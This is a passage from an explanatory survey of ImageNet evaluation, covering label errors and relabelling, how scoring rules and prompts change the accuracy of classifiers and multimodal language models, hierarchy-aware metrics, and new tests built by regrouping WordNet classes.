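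EVA-02 gains just 0.05 points under the new labels because two changes nearly cancel out. Of the 4,150 pictures that show some class but had the wrong label, EVA-02 classifies about 1,400 correctly, and these answers counted as errors under the old labels. But its old score is so high that it must also have given the wrong original label for at least 1,370 of these pictures, about a third, and those answers now count as errors. The small gain therefore doesn't show that the old labels were good enough for the best models. Some of these pictures, like the sidewinder, are easy to misread, and any model might make the same mistake as the label. EVA-02 also trained on labels with the same faults and probably learned some of them.

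### Are the new scores better?

Accepting more answers can raise accuracy even if the labels are no better. On pictures with several classes, EVA-02 names the class of the largest object 59% of the time and one of the accepted classes 91% of the time. Still, pictures with more classes don't seem much easier to classify correctly. EVA-02 scores 91.5% on pictures with one class, 90.7% on those with two and 92.3% on those with six or more, presumably because busier scenes are harder to read, which offsets the advantage of having more accepted answers.

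To get one right answer per picture, Volkov and colleagues cropped the pictures, enlarging the box around an object in all four directions as far as possible without touching another box. This gave 38,628 crops, each with exactly one marked object, which cover 82% of the original picture on average. All eight models they tested scored lower on the crops than on whole pictures, and the giant SigLIP 2 came first, a point ahead of EVA-02. But the crops differ from whole pictures in more than their labels. They contain many objects that the photographer didn't focus on, and networks trained on whole ImageNet pictures have had little training on such objects. The result shows that EVA-02's lead depends on the format of the test, but it doesn't show how much of the lead was due to faulty labels.

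Another objection is that the annotators saw suggestions from models. These came from OpenCLIP, a vision-language model like SigLIP, in the first pass and from multimodal language models in the second. Volkov and colleagues left out the names of the models but concede that the suggestions may have influenced decisions. In an earlier trial on difficult pictures where GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators, they accepted its answer or added it to their own about half the time. This shows that people miss things but don't simply defer to the model.

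The 2020 labels offer a partial check, because Beyer and colleagues took their suggestions only from image classifiers. Volkov and colleagues also scored models against all three older sets of labels. In the table, a label counts as wrong if it isn't among the picture's valid labels, including when the picture has none.

| Labels by | Pictures | Several labels | Original label wrong | EVA-02 | GPT-5.4 |
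|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyer and colleagues | 50,000 | 14.9% | 15.4% | 91.4% | 77.5% |
| Shankar and colleagues | 20,000 | 18.3% | 4.5% | 96.3% | 78.2% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 10,000 | 21.6% | 18.0% | 84.7% | 73.9% |
| Volkov and colleagues | 50,000 | 33.3% | 12.1% | 91.4% | 77.6% |

GPT-5.4 has almost the same accuracy against the labels of Beyer and colleagues as against the new ones, so suggestions from language models can't be the main reason for its gain.

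The table also shows a bigger problem, which is that careful teams disagree about which answers are valid. EVA-02's accuracy is 84.7%, 91.4% or 96.3% depending on who did the relabelling, a wider spread than the differences among the top seven models. The choice of pictures doesn't explain this spread, because EVA-02 scores between 91.0% and 91.4% on each of the three sets with the labels of Volkov and colleagues. Kisel and colleagues had already found that 57% of the validation pictures had been through more than one review, and that the reviews fully agreed on only a little over half of those. Where the reviews did agree, the original label was right for nearly 94% of the pictures.

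*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares the two relabellings of the full validation set image by image. They agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of the images. Both teams reject the label for 3,008 images, only Volkov and colleagues reject it for 2,402, and only Beyer and colleagues reject it for 4,448. The overall error rates are similar, at 12% and 15%, but fewer than a third of the labels that either team rejects are rejected by both.

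### The same picture in two classes

Workers checked pictures against one class at a time, so a picture that came up in the searches for two classes could be accepted for both. As a result, 797 validation pictures are also in the training set under a different label. These duplicates lower a model's test score, although duplicates usually inflate it. The better a network remembers their training labels, the more reliably it gives an answer that counts as wrong. A network that remembered them all and got everything else right would score 98.4%.

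Kisel and colleagues measured accuracy with and without these pictures, and their results imply that EfficientNetV2 got about 27% of the 797 right and OpenCLIP about 44%, while both got more than 85% of the other pictures right. OpenCLIP didn't train on ImageNet's labels, so its low score suggests that many of these pictures have two plausible labels. EfficientNetV2 probably scored even lower because it had memorised its training labels. These pictures lower its overall accuracy by one point, which is as much as separates many neighbouring models in a ranking.

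Kisel and colleagues found 269 validation images with near-duplicates in the training set, such as two photographs of the same dam from slightly different angles. The labels in these pairs mostly match, which could have inflated the score, but excluding the 269 images changed EfficientNetV2's accuracy only from 85.56% to 85.59%.

### Errors in later test sets

Many newer tests reuse ImageNet's pictures or its classes. To estimate how many labels in them are wrong, Volkov and colleagues looked at pictures for which GPT-5.4 and the giant SigLIP 2 give the same answer. On ImageNet-1k, this shared answer is wrong 4.74% of the time by the new labels. On ImageNet-v2, it conflicts with the recorded label 11.15% of the time. If the two models are equally reliable on both, the difference must come from wrong labels. They agree on 6,801 of ImageNet-v2's 10,000 pictures, so the estimate is

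(0.1115 − 0.0474) × 6,801 ≈ 436 wrong labels

The same method puts the number of wrong labels at 433 among the 7,500 pictures of ImageNet-A, 2,861 among 50,889 sketches and 436 among 18,574 ObjectNet pictures. Volkov and colleagues call these lower bounds, because the method misses wrong labels on pictures where the two models disagree. But the method also assumes equal reliability, which is doubtful for ImageNet-A. Its photographs were all misclassified by a ResNet-50, so two other models may well make the same mistake on them.

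Guo's paper, from November 2026, explains why tests made of difficult pictures are especially exposed. Their makers often keep the pictures that existing models get wrong, and a model is also "wrong" when the label is. Let π be the share of wrong labels in the original collection, f the share of all pictures that the models fail on, and c the share of wrongly labelled pictures that they fail on. The share of wrong labels among the pictures kept is then

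θ = π · c / f

Guo tried this on ImageNet's validation set with 66 networks trained on ImageNet's labels. All 66 failed on 1,892 pictures, about 3.8% of the total. Excluding pictures the annotators were unsure about, 61% of these had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% in the whole set. These figures imply that all 66 networks failed on about a fifth of the wrongly labelled pictures but fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Only 11% of the pictures that every network failed on showed a single, correctly labelled object, which is what the maker of a hard test wants.

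ImageNet-Hard is a published test of this type. Its makers kept pictures from ImageNet and similar collections that CLIP could not classify in any of 324 zoomed crops. They removed 2,280 pictures with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong. About half of the test's pictures come from ImageNet's validation set, so Guo could look up the new labels for 5,464 of them and found that 32% contain none of the answers ImageNet-Hard accepts. The other half comes from sketches, ObjectNet and smaller sources. In that half, one annotator who saw no model's answers judged the labels wrong for 41% of the 143 pictures that could be decided.

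ImageNet-A's labels were much more accurate. The same annotator found 10% of them wrong, about the same as in ImageNet itself, with a 95% interval from 5% to 16%. After the filtering, people selected clear pictures of single objects, which probably removed many of the errors. The estimate is rough because the annotator could not decide on 60 of the 200 pictures. Depending on how one counts those, the share of wrong labels is between 7% and 37%.

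Guo also shows that a corrected score depends heavily on the correction method. On the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard, the best of 103 models scores 62.5%. Accepting the newly found classes alongside the original label raises its score to 70.5%, but this rule still rewards a model for naming things that aren't in the picture. Accepting only classes that are in the picture, and leaving out pictures without any, changes the model's score from 64.3% to 65.3%, and the interval for that gain includes zero. The ranking also hardly changes under this stricter rule, with the top ten models moving by at most two places.

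## How should an answer be scored when it is coarser, finer or worded differently?

The scores discussed so far assume that a model always names one of the 1,000 classes. A person who sees a dog in poor light can just say "dog" without guessing the breed. Multimodal language models answer in free text, so they may also say "hot-air balloon" when the class is "balloon", or "seagull", which has no class on the list. Evaluators have to decide how to score such answers, and their decision can change a model's score by more than ten percentage points.

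### Answering "dog" when the breed is unclear

In 2012, Deng, Krause and colleagues, in *Hedging Your Bets*, built a classifier that can answer with any node of the WordNet hierarchy, from a single class up to "entity". An answer is correct if it is the true class or one of its ancestors. Under this rule, a classifier that always says "entity" is never wrong, so Deng and colleagues also gave each correct answer a reward for being specific:

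reward(v) = log₂(number of all classes) − log₂(number of classes under v)

The reward for a correct answer is its information gain in bits, which measures how far the answer narrows down the possibilities. In a hierarchy of four classes, dog and bird might fall under animal, car and boat under vehicle, and everything under entity. A correct "entity" then earns 0, a correct "animal" earns 1 and a correct "dog" earns 2. Wrong answers earn 0. The goal is to maximize the average reward while reaching a required accuracy, such as 90%.

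Their algorithm, DARTS, works with the probabilities of an ordinary classifier:

1. Add up the class probabilities under each general concept, so that p(animal) = p(dog) + p(bird).
2. For each picture, choose the node with the highest reward(v) · p(v). If these answers reach the required accuracy on a validation set, stop.
3. Otherwise, add the same bonus λ to every node's reward and choose the node with the highest (reward(v) + λ) · p(v).
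4. Search for the right λ by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. Raise λ if accuracy is too low and lower it if accuracy is higher than it needs to be.

The bonus favours general answers because they are more likely to be correct. Suppose the classifier assigns a picture probabilities of 50% for dog, 35% for bird, 10% for car and 5% for boat.

| Answer | Probability | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
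|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.50 | **1.00** | 1.50 | 6.00 |
| Animal | 0.85 | 0.85 | **1.70** | 9.35 |
| Entity | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | **10.00** |

The answer changes from "dog" to "animal" to "entity" as λ grows. A picture with a 97% probability of being a dog would still get "dog" at λ = 10, so a single λ produces specific answers for clear pictures and general ones for ambiguous pictures. Deng and colleagues prove that the search finds the best possible trade-off as long as the probabilities vary smoothly from picture to picture. If many pictures had exactly the same probabilities, their answers would all change at the same λ, and accuracy could jump past the target.

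They tested DARTS on the 1,000 classes of the 2010 contest, where their ordinary classifier was right 41.5% of the time. Without any accuracy requirement, DARTS was right 70.5% of the time and gave slightly more information, 42.3% of the maximum against 41.5% for the ordinary classifier. When they required 90% accuracy, DARTS named a class for 28% of the pictures, an intermediate concept for 55% and "entity" for the remaining 17%. A modern classifier would presumably need to give these broader answers much less often.

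Hedging also helps with objects that belong to none of the classifier's classes. Deng and colleagues removed five classes, including the German shepherd and the ambulance, from a smaller set before training. A flat classifier can't label any pictures from those five classes correctly, but DARTS often gave a correct general answer. Iqbal and Gall (2019) later trained a separate network to choose how specific the answer should be for each image or video.

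The 70.5% is not comparable with flat accuracy, because "animal" is a correct answer for any animal. Information gain is a fairer comparison, but it depends on the class list. On ImageNet-1k, a correct "dog" scores 3.1 out of 10 bits because it could mean any of 118 breeds, but a correct "horse" scores all 10 because sorrel is the only class below it. Few users would find "horse" three times as informative as "dog". The required accuracy is also an average over all pictures, so a classifier can meet it and still do badly on particular classes.

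### Class names as part of the test

Zero-shot models such as CLIP classify a picture by comparing it with the class names, so their accuracy depends on how the names are worded.

WordNet's names are a poor choice of labels for zero-shot models, which usually get only the words of a synset, without the definition. If a model gets just the word "crane" for both the bird and the machine, it gives the two classes the same score for every picture. The two "maillot" classes differ only because one of them also includes the words "tank suit".

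OpenAI edited WordNet's class names for CLIP. Kisel and colleagues found the edited list in CLIP's code, tested it with OpenCLIP, and then changed some names again. The first four rows of the table compare WordNet's names with OpenAI's, and the last three compare OpenAI's names with those of Kisel and colleagues.

| Old name | Accuracy | New name | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| sorrel | 0% | common sorrel horse | 98% |
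| bluetick | 0% | Bluetick Coonhound | 78% |
| rock beauty, Holocanthus tricolor | 22% | rock beauty fish | 96% |
| notebook, notebook computer | 16% | notebook computer | 66% |
| canoe | 48% | kayak | 100% |
| vespa | 42% | motor scooter | 82% |
| espresso machine | 50% | espresso machine | 72% |

Sorrel is also a plant, and most people know the word in that sense. OpenCLIP could evidently recognise the horses before the class was renamed. The canoe class's validation pictures all show kayaks, so its new name corrects an error in the test.

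The "espresso machine" class gained 22 points although its name stayed the same. Kisel and colleagues had renamed "coffeemaker" to "coffeepot", which presumably stopped pictures of espresso machines from being assigned to that class. Renaming a class can also move pictures into it from a similar class. Laptops and notebooks look the same, so part of the gain for "notebook" probably came with a loss for "laptop".

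These are the most extreme cases, and even the sorrel's rise from 0% to 98% adds just 0.1 points to the overall score. Kisel and colleagues found their names by trial and error, which suggests that better ones exist. But choosing names by their accuracy on the validation pictures is fitting to the test, even if the model never changes.

### Adding names from the hierarchy

Ge and colleagues used WordNet to improve the class names. They examined 12,605 validation pictures for which CLIP ranked the correct class second to fifth. Some names were too narrow to identify the class on their own. CLIP assigned 96% of the pictures labelled "tusker" to other elephant classes whose names contain "elephant", such as "Asian elephant". Other names were too broad, so CLIP classified hot-air balloons as "airship" instead of "balloon". The class with the highest average score over all pictures was "fig",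 perhaps because captions often use "fig." as an abbreviation for "figure".

Their method first looks for pictures on which CLIP is unsure. It classifies each picture with the bare class names and with three sets of phrases such as "a photo of a big …", and also classifies a mirror image. If the answers differ, it reconsiders the first five classes using longer names of the form "hot-air balloon which is a kind of …", followed by the parent's name. If p is the parent of class c and c₁ to cᵣ are its children, the new score for picture x is

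score(x, c) = max{ s(x, c + p), s(x, c₁ + p), …, s(x, cᵣ + p) }

where s is CLIP's usual similarity score. A picture can now match "balloon" by matching "hot-air balloon".

Ge and colleagues removed two kinds of WordNet parent. Some, such as "artifact" and "physical entity", apply to too many things to help. Others, such as "anthozoan", the parent of sea anemone, probably appeared so rarely in CLIP's training data that adding them would do harm.

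On the unsure pictures, CLIP's accuracy rose from 21.6% to 38.7%, and on the whole validation set it rose from 64.2% to 67.8%. LiT, a similar model from Google, gained 1.2 points. But much of this gain is possible without WordNet. Averaging CLIP's scores over 80 phrases, a standard technique, gives 68.5%, and adding the hierarchy raises that only to 68.9%. On ImageNet-v2 and on sketches, the combination was slightly worse than the phrases alone. The hierarchy thus mostly fixes a sensitivity to wording, which averaging over phrases also reduces.

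### Three ways to question a language model

Kisel and colleagues (2026) compared the usual ways of testing multimodal language models as classifiers, using 31,250 validation images from 625 classes. They tested GPT-4o, Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, LLaVA-OneVision and PaliGemma 2, which all date from 2024 or 2025 and are well behind the leading models of late 2026.

In the closed-world test, the prompt lists all 1,000 class names and the model has to return the one that best describes the main object. GPT-4o gave a name that was not on the list for 5% of the pictures, and LLaVA-OneVision did so for 27%. Earlier researchers counted all such answers as wrong. Kisel and colleagues instead use a text encoder to turn each of these answers and the class names into lists of numbers, then take the most similar class name as the model's answer.

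In the open-world test, the model gets no list of classes. It is prompted for the most specific label that fits the main object, with examples such as "golden retriever puppy", and the text encoder again converts the answer to a class. The table shows accuracy on the original labels, treating near-synonyms such as "laptop" and "notebook" as interchangeable.

| Model | Answers outside the list | Closed world, these count as wrong | Closed world, these converted | Open world |
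|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.3% | 75.4% | 76.4% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 10.5% | 63.9% | 66.7% | 68.7% |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.9% | 64.1% | 64.3% | 59.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 26.8% | 43.4% | 52.7% | 62.0% |

PaliGemma 2, whose prompt could not fit the 1,000 class names, scored 37.1% in the open-world test. LLaVA-OneVision is 21 points behind InternVL3.5 in the strict closed-world test but 3 points ahead in the open-world test. LLaVA-OneVision's low closed-world score must therefore be due more to difficulty handling a long list than to difficulty recognising objects.

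Some answers outside the list were hardly mistakes. About a third of GPT-4o's answers outside the list consisted of words from one of the listed names, 3% were names from OpenAI's list instead of the one in the prompt, and another 6% were some form of "I don't know". Converting GPT-4o's answers outside the list to the nearest name gave the correct class for a third of them.

The score also depends on the text encoder and on whether the encoder receives the class names alone or in short phrases. With the same open-world answers, Qwen3-VL's score ranges from 57.7% to 68.7%. Kisel and colleagues report each model with the encoder that suited it best on these pictures, which slightly inflates the scores. Earlier researchers looked for the class name inside the model's answer and found that open-world tests always gave lower scores than closed-world ones. That result seems to have been due to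 their crude matching.

The third format is multiple choice, usually with four options. Kisel and colleagues tried it on 625 pictures, one per class, and varied the wrong options.

| Wrong options | GPT-4o | LLaVA-OneVision |
|---|---|---|
| Three random classes | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| Three classes with similar names | 95.9% | 88.6% |
| Three classes that EVA-02 often confuses with the labelled one | 90.7% | 79.9% |
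| All 999 other classes (closed world) | 74.7% | 42.6% |

The two models are practically tied with random options, but 32 points apart when they choose from the full list. Random options also hide wrong labels. Annotators had rejected the original label for 88 of the 625 pictures, but GPT-4o disagreed with it only two or three times on average. It must have picked the wrong label for nearly all of the 88 because the other three options fitted even less well.

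Smaller choices in the set-up can have effects just as large. To save money, researchers often send several pictures in one request. Kisel and colleagues found that GPT-4o's accuracy was 86.0% when all ten pictures in a request came from the same class and 75.8% when the classes were mixed. Grouping by class raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy by 13 points. The models tended to give every picture in a request the same label, so sending the validation set in class order inflates the score. Asking for a class number instead of a name lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 4 points and LLaVA-OneVision's by 35.

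For comparison, correcting the labels raised these models' scores by 6 to 11 points. A multimodal language model's published ImageNet accuracy therefore means little unless the report also gives the prompt, the number of images per request and how answers were converted into ImageNet classes.

### Partial credit for free text

Converting every answer to one of the 1,000 classes removes differences in specificity. If a model's output is "dog", the encoder maps it to some breed, and whether it counts as correct is largely luck. Qwen3-VL's answer for a picture labeled "suspension bridge" was "Brooklyn bridge", which is more specific than the label. GPT-4o's answer of "seagull" for a picture of an albatross is wrong, but the conversion must still assign it a class, which might happen to be albatross.

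In *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models*, Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues (2025) place the answer at whichever node of a hierarchy fits it, including general ones, and then compute hierarchical precision and recall, which are based on shared ancestors. If the picture shows a train and the answer is "a mode of transport", precision is 1 because nothing in the answer is wrong, and recall is 0.75 because it leaves out the final detail. Answering "neckwear" for a pith helmet gives a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.50.

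Precision and recall are more informative when reported separately. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues also combine them into a harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which is 0.86 for the train. If the picture shows Stirling Castle and the answer is a French château, precision and recall are both 0.83, and so is their mean. A true but vague answer and a false but specific one therefore get nearly the same combined score, and only precision shows that the second contains an error.

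These measures unfairly penalise a correct answer that is finer than the label. If a model says "hot-air balloon" for a picture labelled "balloon", recall is 1 but precision falls slightly below 1, as if the extra detail were wrong. This could matter for ImageNet-1k, because 350 of its classes have more specific concepts below them in WordNet. One could accept every descendant of the label, as the method of Ge and colleagues in effect does with children. But then a model that called a party balloon a hot-air balloon would get full marks, and one couldn't detect the mistake from the label alone.

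Measures of text similarity agree only weakly with hierarchical precision, so they don't make the hierarchy unnecessary. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues drew 100,000 pairs of labels from each of two hierarchies, one of 10,000 species and one built from Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia, and checked whether text measures ranked the pairs in the same order as hierarchical precision did. On a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, an exact match of the words scored only 0.01. ROUGE, which counts shared words, scored 0.18 for the species and 0.17 for Wikidata, probably because names like "gray seal" contain the name of the parent. The best result, 0.35 on both, came from using CLIP to compare the label with a picture.

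This is also a reason to be cautious about nearest-name conversion, because encoders measure how similar two phrases are, which is only loosely related to whether one thing is a kind of the other. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues found that different similarity measures often placed the same answer at different nodes, so a taxonomy-aware score still depends on the converter. They also report that large commercial models were better than smaller public ones at giving more general or more specific answers on request, a difference that accuracy doesn't capture.

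### Right about the species, wrong about the family

A model that recognizes an anemone fish in a picture should also recognize it as a vertebrate. Tan, Qing and Gong (2025) tested this in *The LLM Bottleneck* with about a million four-choice questions. They asked one question about each picture at every level of the hierarchy. The wrong options were the three other labels from the same level that SigLIP rated most similar to the picture. A model's answers about a picture count as consistent only if they are correct at every level.

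| Model | Animals: class right | Animals: all levels right | Artefacts: class right | Artefacts: all levels right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 67.7% | 86.1% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (72B) | 80.5% | 64.1% | 85.6% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3-VL (32B) | 77.9% | 59.6% | 84.0% | 25.1% |
| SigLIP | 86.9% | 24.4% | 87.2% | 6.4% |

The test covers 397 animal and 491 artefact classes from ImageNet-1k. It is strict because a model must be right at every level of a path, and paths have up to eleven levels for animals and seven for artefacts. A model that got each of eight levels right 95% of the time, with independent mistakes, would be fully consistent on only 66% of the pictures. GPT-4o was right at 93% of the levels for animals, so its consistency score of 67.7% mostly reflects the accumulation of occasional mistakes.

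For artefacts it was right at only 70% of the levels, and WordNet is probably part of the problem. Tan and colleagues found "instrument" and "musical instrument" listed side by side under "device", so a question could have two correct answers. They removed such cases, along with the tusker, which WordNet places directly under mammal, although Ge and colleagues put it under elephant. Yet when Tan and colleagues gave GPT-4o the correct class name instead of the picture, its answers followed WordNet's whole path for only 42% of the artefacts, compared with 90% of the ImageNet animals and 99% of the species in a collection of bird photographs. If a model given the object's name departs from the path more often than not, the path may not be how most people would classify the object.

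An ordinary classifier can avoid this inconsistency. DARTS, for example, adds up the probabilities of the breeds to get the probability of "dog", so "dog" can never be less probable than "beagle". Language models can be inconsistent because they answer each level as a separate question. A user who needs consistent answers could ask only for the class and look up the broader categories in the hierarchy, but then a mistake about the class can make the general category wrong too, even where the model would have got it right if asked directly.

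Tan and colleagues blame the language part of open-source models, not the part that processes images. They trained simple classifiers on Qwen2.5-VL (7B)'s internal representations of pictures, and these were more accurate and more consistent than the model's own answers. This was true even when they used only the last layer, so that layer evidently still contained the information about the picture. Without pictures, the same model followed the whole path through a hierarchy of just four levels for only 64% of the bird species. Adding the complete bird taxonomy to the prompt hardly helped.

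The comparison is somewhat unfair to the language model, since only the simple classifiers were trained on the correct answers. Tan and colleagues also found that similar classifiers could recover the hierarchy almost perfectly from the model's representations of the class names. This suggests that the model contains much of the information about the hierarchy but fails to use it when answering.

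Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*. They compared seven language models, including versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, with multimodal models built from them. All the questions were in text. For example, a model might read that there is a dog on a yellow surfboard and have to say whether the scene contains any mammals. To get credit, it also had to correctly answer four other versions of the question, each with an unrelated word such as "fruit" in place of "mammals".

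The multimodal model did better in six of the seven pairs, even though the task included no pictures. But when Qin and colleagues asked direct category questions, such as whether a cat is a feline, the two models in most pairs did about equally well. The relations between concepts inside the models had also hardly changed. Training on pictures thus seems to have helped the models apply category information they already contained.

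For the Qwen2.5 pair, Qin and colleagues found that the multimodal model was more accurate when the specific thing looked like other members of the general category, as a horse looks like other equines. Visual similarity did little to predict the model's accuracy for "animal", which covers things that look very different. The link between similarity and accuracy was weaker for the text-only model and could have been due to chance. This is only a correlation, but it fits the finding that WordNet's groups are easiest to learn from pictures when their members look alike.

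## How are the sub-trees used to build new tests?

Every ImageNet class has a place in WordNet, so researchers can build new tests by regrouping the classes, without collecting or labelling any new pictures. For example, they can train a classifier on some breeds of dog and see whether it recognises other breeds as dogs. The general findings from these tests mostly hold when researchers group the classes differently, but the size of an effect often changes, and in one case the ranking of the methods changed too.

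### Merging classes into superclasses

The simplest way to build a test is to pick a few WordNet nodes and treat all the ImageNet classes below each one as a single class, or superclass. *Creating a custom dataset by superclassing ImageNet* describes how to do this with the robustness library, a toolkit for neural networks. The user either lists the nodes or asks for a certain number of superclasses, and the software collects the ImageNet classes below each node. It can also reduce every superclass to the size of the smallest. Without that step, a dog superclass, with its 118 breeds, would be larger than the others.

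One of the library's ready-made sets, mixed_10, consists of the classes dog, bird, insect, monkey, car, cat, truck, fruit, fungus and boat. Mistaking a beagle for a basset doesn't count as an error on this set, because both are dogs, but mistaking it for a tabby does.

Superclasses with the same name can refer to different WordNet nodes. In the set mixed_10, "cat" is the node for all felines, including tigers, while in geirhos_16 it is the domestic cat. Superclasses in the same set can also overlap. The set big_12 contains both dog and carnivore, so a picture of a beagle fits two classes unless someone removes dogs from one of them. ImageNet-1k itself avoids this overlap because none of its classes is an ancestor of another.

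Choosing nodes automatically can produce worse groups than choosing them by hand. In *BREEDS*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) examined 36 superclasses that an earlier project had made by clustering WordNet automatically. "Organism" covered the whole animal kingdom, while "produce" covered only fruit and vegetables. "Covering" included window shades, pyjamas and football helmets, and shared 49 classes with "commodity". When Santurkar and colleagues asked people to sort pictures into two unnamed groups, people did better with hand-made groups than with automatic ones. A classifier can therefore score low on merged classes because the groups are poorly chosen.

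### Training on some breeds and testing on others

Santurkar and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that has learned "dog" from a few breeds recognises other breeds. They needed superclasses that are similar in breadth, have members that look alike, and don't overlap. WordNet's nodes often don't meet these requirements, because the dog sub-tree is 25 times the size of the cat sub-tree, "covering" includes both umbrellas and roofs, and some nodes have several parents.

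They therefore edited the hierarchy by hand. They deleted nodes unrelated to appearance, such as "covering", and collapsed levels that were too fine. They also inserted placeholder nodes so that groups of similar breadth, such as dog, cat and flower, ended up at the same depth. They gave each remaining node a single parent and left out some ImageNet classes that didn't fit anywhere.

A program can then take the superclasses at a chosen depth, draw the same number of ImageNet classes for each, and split each superclass's classes at random into two halves. A network trains on one half and is tested on pictures from the other. In the Living-17 test, for example, the network learns "dog" from bloodhounds and Pekinese and must then recognise the Great Pyrenees and the papillon as dogs. The table gives the results for a ResNet-50.

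| Test | Superclasses | ImageNet classes in each | Accuracy on the training half's classes | Accuracy on the other half | Other half, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 13 | 20 | 91.5% | 62.5% | 79.3% |
| Entity-30 | 30 | 8 | 89.3% | 51.2% | 77.6% |
| Living-17 | 17 | 4 | 92.4% | 58.2% | 86.0% |
| Non-living-26 | 26 | 4 | 88.1% | 41.8% | 76.6% |

The network's accuracy was 29 to 46 percentage points lower on the classes it hadn't trained on. This was still far better than chance, which is 6% for Living-17, so the network had learned something the members of a group have in common. Retraining only the last layer on pictures of those classes recovered much of the loss, so the earlier layers evidently already computed useful features of them.

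People coped much better. Santurkar and colleagues showed annotators pictures from two superclasses without naming them, then asked them to assign new pictures to one group or the other. Accuracy fell only slightly when the new pictures came from the other half of the subclasses. In the same two-way format, the best network beat the annotators on familiar subclasses but did worse on unfamiliar ones. The comparison favours people, though, because they can recognise a group of dogs without being given the word "dog", and most annotators had presumably seen plenty of breeds before.

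A different hierarchy would change the size of the drop in accuracy. When Santurkar and colleagues split each superclass into two halves that were less closely related, the networks did considerably worse on the half they had not been trained on.

The hand-edited groups also have faults. In Entity-30, the network learns "footwear" partly from one of the two maillot classes, whose pictures show bathing suits. Other splits are too easy because they put near-identical classes on opposite sides, such as laptop and notebook or breastplate and cuirass in Non-living-26. Still, accuracy fell sharply in all four tests for networks from AlexNet to DenseNet-121, so the finding that networks of that period generalised poorly to unfamiliar kinds probably doesn't depend on the exact groups.

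Those networks were trained only on the training half. A current model trained on captioned pictures from the web has almost certainly been trained on pictures of papillons, probably including some with captions that call them dogs. Its score on the same pictures would be little evidence of how it handles breeds it has never seen.

### Keeping whole branches apart

BREEDS divides each superclass between training and testing, whereas tieredImageNet assigns each category entirely to one or the other. Ren, Triantafillou and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-Learning for Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Classification*, built tieredImageNet for few-shot learning, in which a system must learn new classes from a few pictures. In each round, the system gets one or five labelled pictures of each of five new classes and then sorts further pictures into those classes.

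An older test, miniImageNet, used 100 ImageNet classes, with the pipe organ, for example, in training and the electric guitar in testing. A system could therefore do well on new classes partly because they resembled those used in training. Ren and colleagues instead took 34 higher-level WordNet categories, such as musical instrument, and assigned 20 to training, 6 to validation and 8 to testing. They removed classes that belonged to more than one category, leaving 608, which Bertinetto and colleagues later used to study the severity of mistakes.

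Some test categories are closer to the training categories than others. "Geological formation" has little resemblance to anything in training, but "working dog" is similar to the training categories "hound" and "terrier". Ren and colleagues note this and say they wanted test categories at various distances from training. Each category has 10 to 30 classes, so the 118 dog breeds couldn't all be in one category. A hierarchy that kept all dogs in one group would produce a different test, with dogs on only one side of the split.

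Ren and colleagues used a prototypical network as their baseline. It averages the features of each class's labelled pictures and assigns a new picture to the class with the nearest average.

| Labelled pictures per class | miniImageNet | tieredImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| One | 43.6% | 46.5% |
| Five | 59.1% | 66.2% |

Accuracy was higher on tieredImageNet than on miniImageNet, despite the stricter separation. This may be because the network had 351 training classes on tieredImageNet and only 64 on miniImageNet, so the comparison doesn't show whether the separation makes a difference. Isolating the effect of the branches would require splitting the same 608 classes at random and comparing the results.

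### Counting hops from the 1,000 classes

The full ImageNet collection has about 20,000 classes that are not in ImageNet-1k. In 2013, Frome and colleagues proposed using them to test early zero-shot methods. These methods used word vectors, which are lists of numbers computed from the words that tend to occur near a given word in text. They were trained on pictures of the 1,000 ImageNet-1k classes to learn how a picture's features relate to these vectors. Given a picture of an unseen class, they chose the class name whose vector fitted best.

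The tests group the unseen classes by how many links, or hops, separate them from the 1,000 classes. The "2-hops" set has about 1,500 classes, "3-hops" has about 7,700 and includes the first set, and "all" has about 20,000. *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017) compared ten methods, and the best of them scored 9.3%, 2.3% and 1.0% on the three sets. The best scores in *Isometric Propagation Network for Generalized Zero-shot Learning* (2021) were 27.1% on 2-hops and 6.8% on 3-hops.

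The number of classes, rather than distance, could explain much of the fall from 9.3% to 2.3%, because the larger set has five times as many classes to choose from. *Zero-Shot Learning* also includes sets chosen by how many pictures the classes have, regardless of distance. On those sets, the same method fell from 10.8% with 1,000 classes to 3.4% with 5,000.

Hascoet, Ariki and Takiguchi (2019), in *On zero-shot recognition of generic objects*, found more basic faults. The sets are misnamed, since "2-hops" contains the classes one link from a training class and "3-hops" those within two links. Both sets also mix general concepts with their hyponyms. Raptor and cathartid (a New World vulture) are both test classes, so a method that answers "raptor" for a cathartid gets no credit, even though the answer is correct.

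This fault makes methods look less accurate than they are. On the smallest set, one method's measured accuracy was 21.8%, but Hascoet and colleagues calculate that between 27.8% and 40.4% of its answers were correct. They can't narrow the range because a picture labelled only "raptor" may or may not show a cathartid.

More seriously, a method can do well without learning anything about the unseen classes. Hascoet and colleagues matched each test class to its nearest training class in WordNet. If an ordinary classifier labels a picture "vulture", for example, their method can answer "cathartid". It scored 20.3% on the smallest set, more than twice the best result from the 2017 comparison.

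They explain its success with a ratio, which they average over all test classes:

r(c) = (distance from c to the nearest training class) / (distance from c to the nearest other test class)

Suppose that horse and television are training classes, and zebra and laptop are test classes. If zebra is two links from horse and four from laptop, its ratio is the first distance divided by the second, or 0.5. A classifier that calls every zebra a horse then solves the test, because no other test class resembles a horse. The smallest set has an average ratio of 0.55.

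Hascoet and colleagues built a new test from 500 classes with the highest possible ratio. The classes don't overlap, their names are reasonably common and unambiguous, and a network trained in the ordinary way could classify the selected pictures.

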